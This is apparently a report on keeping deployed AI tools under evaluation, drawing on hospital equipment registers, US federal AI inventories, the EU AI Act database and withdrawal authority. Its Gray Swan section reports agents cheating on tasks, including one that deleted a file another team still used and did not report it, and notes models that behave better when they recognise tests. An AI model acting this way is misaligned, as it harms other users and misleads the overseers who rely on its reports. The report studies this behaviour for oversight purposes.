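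Testers can make test cases harder for a model to recognize, for example by basing them on real tasks. They can also compare test results with the model's behavior in use. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior whenever it uses tools for customers, which the company says takes significant compute. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If monitors become less reliable as models get better at recognizing tests, comparing test results with behavior in use will be less informative.

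### Tests that go out of date

Even a private test that no model recognizes will eventually need replacing. A new medical guideline can make an answer on a hospital's list wrong. The model that grades the answers may become unavailable, and so may the model under test. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but before the final evaluation Google retired it and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

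Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, propose a standard record for AI test results that would make such changes easier to see. Each score comes with a description of exactly what was measured. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is recorded as its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 version, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The record also has a field for whether the test is maintained, deprecated or superseded by a newer version.

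That field is a useful start, but it is voluntary, and the record omits it if nobody fills it in. The main proposal also has no rule for when to retire a test. An organization could set its own, such as replacing a test once its questions have leaked or every current model gets nearly full marks.

Old results are often hard to compare with new ones. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and measure, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent about half the time. So if a company's score this year is slightly below another organization's score from last year, the difference may come from how they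 ran the test.

When a test does need replacing, it is safest to run the old and new versions side by side, as laboratories do with a new batch of reagent. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on the old test and 84 percent on the new one in the same week. If next year's model scores 87 percent on the new test, it has probably improved, even though 87 is lower than 90. As with Zara's reviewers, a single correction for the six-point gap may not fit every kind of question.

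### Calibrating the test

Hospitals must also make sure their test instruments are accurate. An analyzer that reads 8 percent high would show a weak shock of 115 joules as 124, which is within ZOLL's range, so the technician would pass the defibrillator. To prevent this, the hospital has a certified facility compare the analyzer with a more accurate instrument. That instrument is calibrated against a better one, and so on up to a national standard.

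AI tests have no equivalent of the national standard for a unit such as the joule, which every laboratory accepts. No laboratory has a reference sample of honesty or good medical advice, but testers can still check parts of the test.

Evaluators can start by checking the test's answers. Kelly and colleagues first checked that people could solve the questions, which left 251 groups of them. They then audited those groups and discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers and variants that changed the task. Without the audit, some flaws in the test would have been counted as model errors.

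The grader needs checking too. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the exam, and Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed only the answers Gemini had marked wrong, questioning about 3 percent of them. That low rate is reassuring, but the review is more like comparing two analyzers than calibrating one, because both models could make the same mistake. It also couldn't find wrong answers that Gemini had accepted.

Planting a known fault gives a better check, since the tester knows what the test should find. Kaplan did this by training models on harmful advice. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does something similar for cheating. It puts loopholes into coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a person or another model to judge what happened. But an agent that ignores the planted loophole may still find one that nobody planted.

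To check that the test stays the same from year to year, a company could download a model with public weights, keep the file and its software unchanged, and run the test on it every time. If the model's score moves by more than the usual variation, the test or the grader has changed. This would check the test the way the water phantom checks the scanner, but it wouldn't show whether the test was right in the first place.

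### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

A buyer who can't do all this may be able to use an outsider's tests. On December 1, 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan tests new model releases, publishes the results and keeps the questions private.

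One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and the agent attempts each version of a scenario five times. Faisal describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

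| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The largest differences are far too big to be due to chance, and they matter to buyers. A company that switches between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash could get a very different agent, even though both models come from Google. The small differences are much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent is what an agent would score if it cheated in one of five attempts at one scenario and never in the other 24.

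A low score may also not hold for harder work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. One explanation it offers is that training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. A model that recognizes Gray Swan's scenarios as tests could also behave better in them than it does in use.

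Gray Swan's independence is also open to question. Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant business with them. The letter doesn't cover a public tracker run from outside, but the same concern applies. Gray Swan is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. This collaboration doesn't seem to have protected Nvidia from bad results so far, since one of its models did very badly on a test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

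Gray Swan runs its tests mainly when a new model is released. If a developer altered the model a month later without changing its name, the published score could stay the same. The tracker also can't test a buyer's own instructions, tools and data. A company that lets an agent delete files should therefore write a few test scenarios of its own, keep them private and rerun them whenever it changes what the agent can do.

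## Registers, responsibility and the power to withdraw a system

Before a hospital or company can retest its AI systems, it has to know which ones it has. Hospitals already keep a register of their equipment. If a manufacturer recalls one batch of defibrillator batteries, a hospital group with 400 defibrillators can look up the affected devices and send a technician to the right wards the same morning. Without a register, the technician would have to check all 400.

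A manager can also use the register to see which inspections are overdue and which department to call about them. The repair histories in the register are the evidence for changing maintenance intervals, and hospitals can pool these histories if they all record the same information.

Even well-equipped hospitals struggle to keep one complete list. *From fix-it shop to enterprise partner* (Tsering, 2026) describes the clinical engineering department at Stanford Health Care in California, which uses install dates, maintenance histories and end-of-life dates to decide which devices to replace. Marco Salvaggio, who manages the department's data analysis, says that clinical engineering, cybersecurity, clinical operations and the staff who track fixed assets often keep separate inventories, and that hospitals should link them. An AI tool could easily be missing from all of these inventories, because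 radiology may have bought it and IT installed it, and there is no physical device for a technician to find.

### A sample entry for an AI tool

Here is what an entry for the brain-bleed tool might look like, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | Equivalent for a defibrillator |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Brain-bleed tool, version 4.2, installed January 12, 2026 | Model and serial number |
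| Supplier | Vendor's name and a contact for urgent faults | Maker and service provider |
| Intended use | Moves suspected bleeds up the reading list; not for ruling out a bleed | Description |
| Patients and scanners | Adults from the emergency department; two named CT scanners | None |
| Outside models and settings | No outside model; flags scores above 0.5; version of the image-resizing program | Settings only |
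| Site | Main hospital | Location |
| Owner | A named neuroradiologist and a deputy | Owning department |
| Baseline result | Flagged 180 of 200 bleeds and 5% of other scans; all scores saved | Acceptance test |
| Last test | Stored scans, November 2: no answers changed. Fresh scans, September 14: 285 of 320 bleeds flagged | Last inspection |
| Next test | Stored scans, December 7. Fresh scans, May 2027 | Next inspection |
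| Triggers for an extra test | New version, scanner or patient group; alarm on weekly flags | Repair or upgrade |
| Fallback | Version 4.1, or reading scans in order of arrival | Spare device |

Equipment registers have no equivalent of the field for patients and scanners because a defibrillator's output doesn't depend on who the patient is. For a model, this field can matter more than any other, as it would have at Vanderbilt when the hospital extended its suicide-risk model to more patients.

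The register's field for outside models matters most in a recall. A hospital may be using the same language model inside three products from three vendors, one that drafts radiology reports, one that summarizes records and one that answers patients' messages. If the model's developer finds a fault in it, the hospital could find all three products by searching this field, whereas a search by product name would miss them.

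Unlike a spare device, a second copy of a faulty AI tool has the same fault, so the hospital needs an earlier version to fall back on or a way to work without the tool.

### What government registers record

The US government publishes lists of its own AI uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued the current rules in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, requires each agency to inventory its AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB publishes the agencies' combined lists in its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*.

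OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field an agency may have to fill in when it reports its uses of AI. The agency gives each use's purpose, outputs, start date, supplier and stage of development. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Once a high-impact use is fully deployed, the agency must also answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether it tested the system beforehand and whether it has a process for ongoing monitoring.

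The form has no field for test results, the model's version, or the date of the last or next test. A reader can therefore learn that an agency tested a system but not how well it performed. For 20 common kinds of use, such as drafting documents and writing code, an agency can report only that the use exists, unless it is high-impact.

The agencies should have more in their own files. Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must complete an impact assessment that includes a schedule for reassessing the system, a procedure for reassessing it after significant changes, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. The agency must also monitor the system during use. Vought therefore requires a form of all three approaches (calendar, change and monitoring), and the person who signs is something like the system's owner. But the public can't see that person's name, because the inventory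 has only a field for an email address, which the agency may replace with a general one.

A second memo, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers contracts under solicitations issued since September 30, 2025. These contracts must let the agency evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own data. The data should resemble what the system handles in real use, and the vendor should not be able to see it. The vendor must provide the access and time needed for these evaluations. These terms are stronger than most hospitals could probably negotiate, but they don't require an agency to publish what it finds.

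The Defense Department is exempt from listing its individual uses of AI, but it still has to buy AI. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical purchase through the department's main process for buying software. They found little or no guidance on tracing models, deciding when to retrain them or managing drift, though supplementary documents filled some of the gaps.

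The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, but providers will probably have little to register before the end of 2027. The duty to register formally applies from August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III), such as hiring and policing, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

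Some older systems may never enter the database. The rules apply to systems already on the market when they take effect only if the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider could therefore avoid the new duties by leaving an old system unchanged, which discourages needed improvements.

Bauer Group's *EU Database Registration*, an unfinished company guide to the law, lists the information a provider must enter about a system. This includes its name, version, purpose and status, and the countries where it is available, but no test results. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* adds that providers who use an exemption from the high-risk rules must still register, but with less information than before.

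The European Union (2024) also requires public bodies to register their use of a system, in a non-public section if the use concerns law enforcement or migration. Private users don't have to register, so a regulator couldn't use the database to find everyone running a faulty system. Registration covers the list of sensitive uses, but a medical tool usually counts as high-risk because it is a regulated product, so the brain-bleed tool would probably not be in the database.

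| Register | What an entry covers | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital equipment register | One device | In the maintenance record |
| AI inventory under the American College of Radiology's parameter | One tool | Acceptance test |
| US federal inventories | One use of AI | Only whether testing took place |
| EU database | One system, plus its use by public bodies | None |

Only the two hospital registers would help someone decide whether a system still works. Participants in the College's ARCH-AI program are also expected to keep an inventory. The government registers are mainly for public accountability, and it is useful for people to know that an agency uses AI to make decisions about them. But a hospital that copied the federal form would have a list of its tools that didn't show which tests were overdue.

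### Why hospitals don't monitor their AI

Someone has to keep the register and run the tests. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on AI in health care, 19 of them in the US. Ten worked in clinical informatics, which deals with hospitals' data and software. Five were experts in law or ethics, three were computer scientists and three were clinicians.

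Nearly all the participants discussed drift or problems with data and models, but the researchers found no hospital with a structured and well-funded plan for maintaining its AI. One chief medical informatics officer said that about five years earlier, "we weren't monitoring anything", so the hospital decided to check at least once a year. Another participant had worked at an institution where a laboratory computer system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

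The interviews suggest several causes. People tended to think monitoring was someone else's job. A computer scientist said it wasn't the researcher's role, but doubted the hospital's IT team could do it either, because old software already overwhelmed them. Hospitals were also afraid of being "left behind" if they slowed down to fix known problems. Harm is also hard to see, because one nurse may notice that a tool did badly for a certain kind of patient and another may notice the same thing months later, without anyone connecting the two.

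Owens and colleagues also propose that hospitals may avoid looking for harm because not looking makes them harder to hold liable. They call this strategic ignorance. It is plausible, but the interviews don't establish it. They show that people knew about drift and that hospitals did little about it, which a shortage of money or staff would also explain.

The sample was small, and the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals. All the participants did some academic research, so the study provides little evidence about small hospitals, which probably monitor less. Some large hospitals, such as the Mayo Clinic, monitor more than these interviews suggest.

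*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI found none that described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch, though nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil doesn't identify the review, so readers can't check how its authors chose the studies.

Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" at launch goes further than the figure supports. A paper about building a model might leave out how the hospital looks after it. Even if the 12 were a random sample, about a fifth of all such studies could still describe a formal mechanism. The figure is consistent with the interviews but adds little to them.

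### Who should do the work

Clinical engineers already do much of what an AI register requires. They run acceptance tests, track due dates, respond to recalls and deal with vendors. At Stanford, according to Tsering, they increasingly help to introduce and validate new technology as well as repair it. Tsering works in Stanford's communications and wrote the article for a week celebrating the profession. But a technician who can measure a shock may not know how to compare two versions of a model or judge whether a scan shows a bleed. Clinical engineers also have a heavy workload.

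IT staff can see software versions and logs and are often the first to learn of an update, but they usually can't tell whether a medical answer is right. One computer scientist told Owens and colleagues that IT departments were "too busy keeping the lights on" to recalibrate models.

Clinicians can judge the answers, but they see patients one by one and have little time to look for patterns. A legal expert in the study compared relying on clinicians to taking every player off a soccer field except the goalkeeper.

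The supplier knows the model best, can compare results from all its customers, and is the only party that can repair most faults. But it may not know when a hospital's scanners or mix of patients have changed, and it has an interest in a good result. Vought allows federal agencies to let vendors do the testing if the agency watches closely and gets enough detail to reproduce the results where practicable. A hospital could accept a supplier's tests on the same terms, but it should set the pass mark itself.

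No single group has the skills, access and time to do all the work of re-evaluating AI systems, so the hospital has to divide it and put one person in charge. One participant in the interview study suggested hospital laboratories as a model. Under US law, each certified laboratory has a director, who can delegate tasks but remains responsible for the testing, and the laboratory has to check a test locally even if the FDA has approved it. A director for AI could ask clinical engineering to keep the register, IT to report new versions, a medical physicist or data analyst to run the tests, and clinicians to decide which answers are correct.

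The staff time needed depends mainly on how many tools the hospital has. If each tool takes 4 hours a month for stored cases and control charts, plus 40 hours a year for a test on fresh cases, the total is 88 hours a year per tool. A hospital with 20 tools then needs 1,760 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. A hospital with three tools needs only 264 hours, too few to justify hiring a specialist, so small hospitals would do better to share one.

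Staff turnover adds to the cost. One informatician described training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs. A good register helps because a new employee can read what their predecessor tested and why.

### Who can switch a tool off

The FDA has hired ECRI, a US nonprofit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract at a conference on November 18, 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part and has begun receiving reports of AI problems through its existing network. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals, so it's too early to judge what the project will produce.

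He also urged hospitals to answer the question "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management divides this into three decisions: overriding the tool at once, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again.

A hospital could reasonably give these decisions to different people. Any radiologist can ignore the brain-bleed tool's flag on one scan. The radiologist on duty should be able to suspend the tool at any hour without waiting for a committee, since a needless suspension only means reading scans in order of arrival for a few hours. Restarting the tool should be harder, because staff with a growing backlog will want it back. Its owner should first require it to pass the acceptance test again.

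Suspending a tool isn't always safer, though. Suppose the brain-bleed tool's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent, below the hospital's pass mark. Of 10 scans with bleeds each week, it still moves 8 to the top of the list. If the hospital switches it off, all 10 are read in the usual order. As long as radiologists read every scan carefully, the weakened tool is better than none, and the hospital could keep it while the vendor works on a repair. But if radiologists have started to hurry through the scans it doesn't flag, the two patients whose bleeds it misses may be worse off than they would be without the tool. After a failed test, the hospital should therefore decide promptly whether to suspend the tool, based on what would happen without it.

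A hospital can also lose the staff it would fall back on if it withdrew an AI system. Suppose an AI reports 200 normal chest X-rays a day by itself, and a radiologist can read 25 an hour. Switching the AI off would add eight hours of work a day. If the hospital has already cut that radiologist's job, it can't realistically switch the AI off, even if its protocol requires it to. Health Data Management suggests drills to test the protocol, and turning the AI off for a day would reveal this problem.

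Memo M-25-21 requires federal agencies to withdraw some AI systems. An agency must have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs badly until the problem is fixed, and must stop using it for good if the risk can't be properly reduced. It must also stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the memo's minimum practices, such as testing and monitoring. These requirements are much stronger than New York's hiring law, which lets an employer keep using a tool after a bad audit.

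But Vought sets no level of performance at which an agency must act. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. This exception is reasonable because abruptly switching off a system can itself hurt people, but it could also protect a system that an agency has become too dependent on to give up.

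### Models that a hospital rents

Many AI tools run on a model that the hospital uses over the internet without holding a copy. The hospital can't look inside the model, keep it from changing or restore an earlier version. But it can still send the model scans and measure how many bleeds it detects, just as a technician can measure a defibrillator's shock without opening the device.

Vought tells agencies without access to a model to do this, or to give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second method is weaker because the vendor runs the test itself, and it conflicts with M-25-22's advice to keep test data away from the vendor. Even the first method shows the vendor the test inputs, though the hospital can keep the correct answers to itself. M-25-22 requires contracts to forbid vendors from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without its consent. A hospital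 could ask for the same promise but would have trouble checking it, so it should replace some of its test cases every year.

If a model's answers to 12 of 200 stored cases change overnight, outside testing can't show whether the cause is a new model, a different setting or a faulty server. Only the supplier can find out, so the contract should set a deadline for the supplier to explain the change. The hospital should also save the model's answers to the stored cases with the model's register entry, because they identify the model better than its name does.

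The supplier of a rented model can also withdraw it. If the supplier redirects requests to a newer model, as Google did while its researchers were writing Humanity's First Exam, the hospital could end up using an untested model on patients. Vought wants agencies' contracts to keep the components needed to run and monitor a system available for as long as the agency needs them. A small hospital probably can't get that promise, so its fallback shouldn't depend on the same supplier.

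The hospital also needs its own way to stop using the model. This is easy if the model is a separate program. If it is built into the hospital's electronic records system, there may be no switch that turns off only the model. The hospital should ask the supplier for one before signing the contract.
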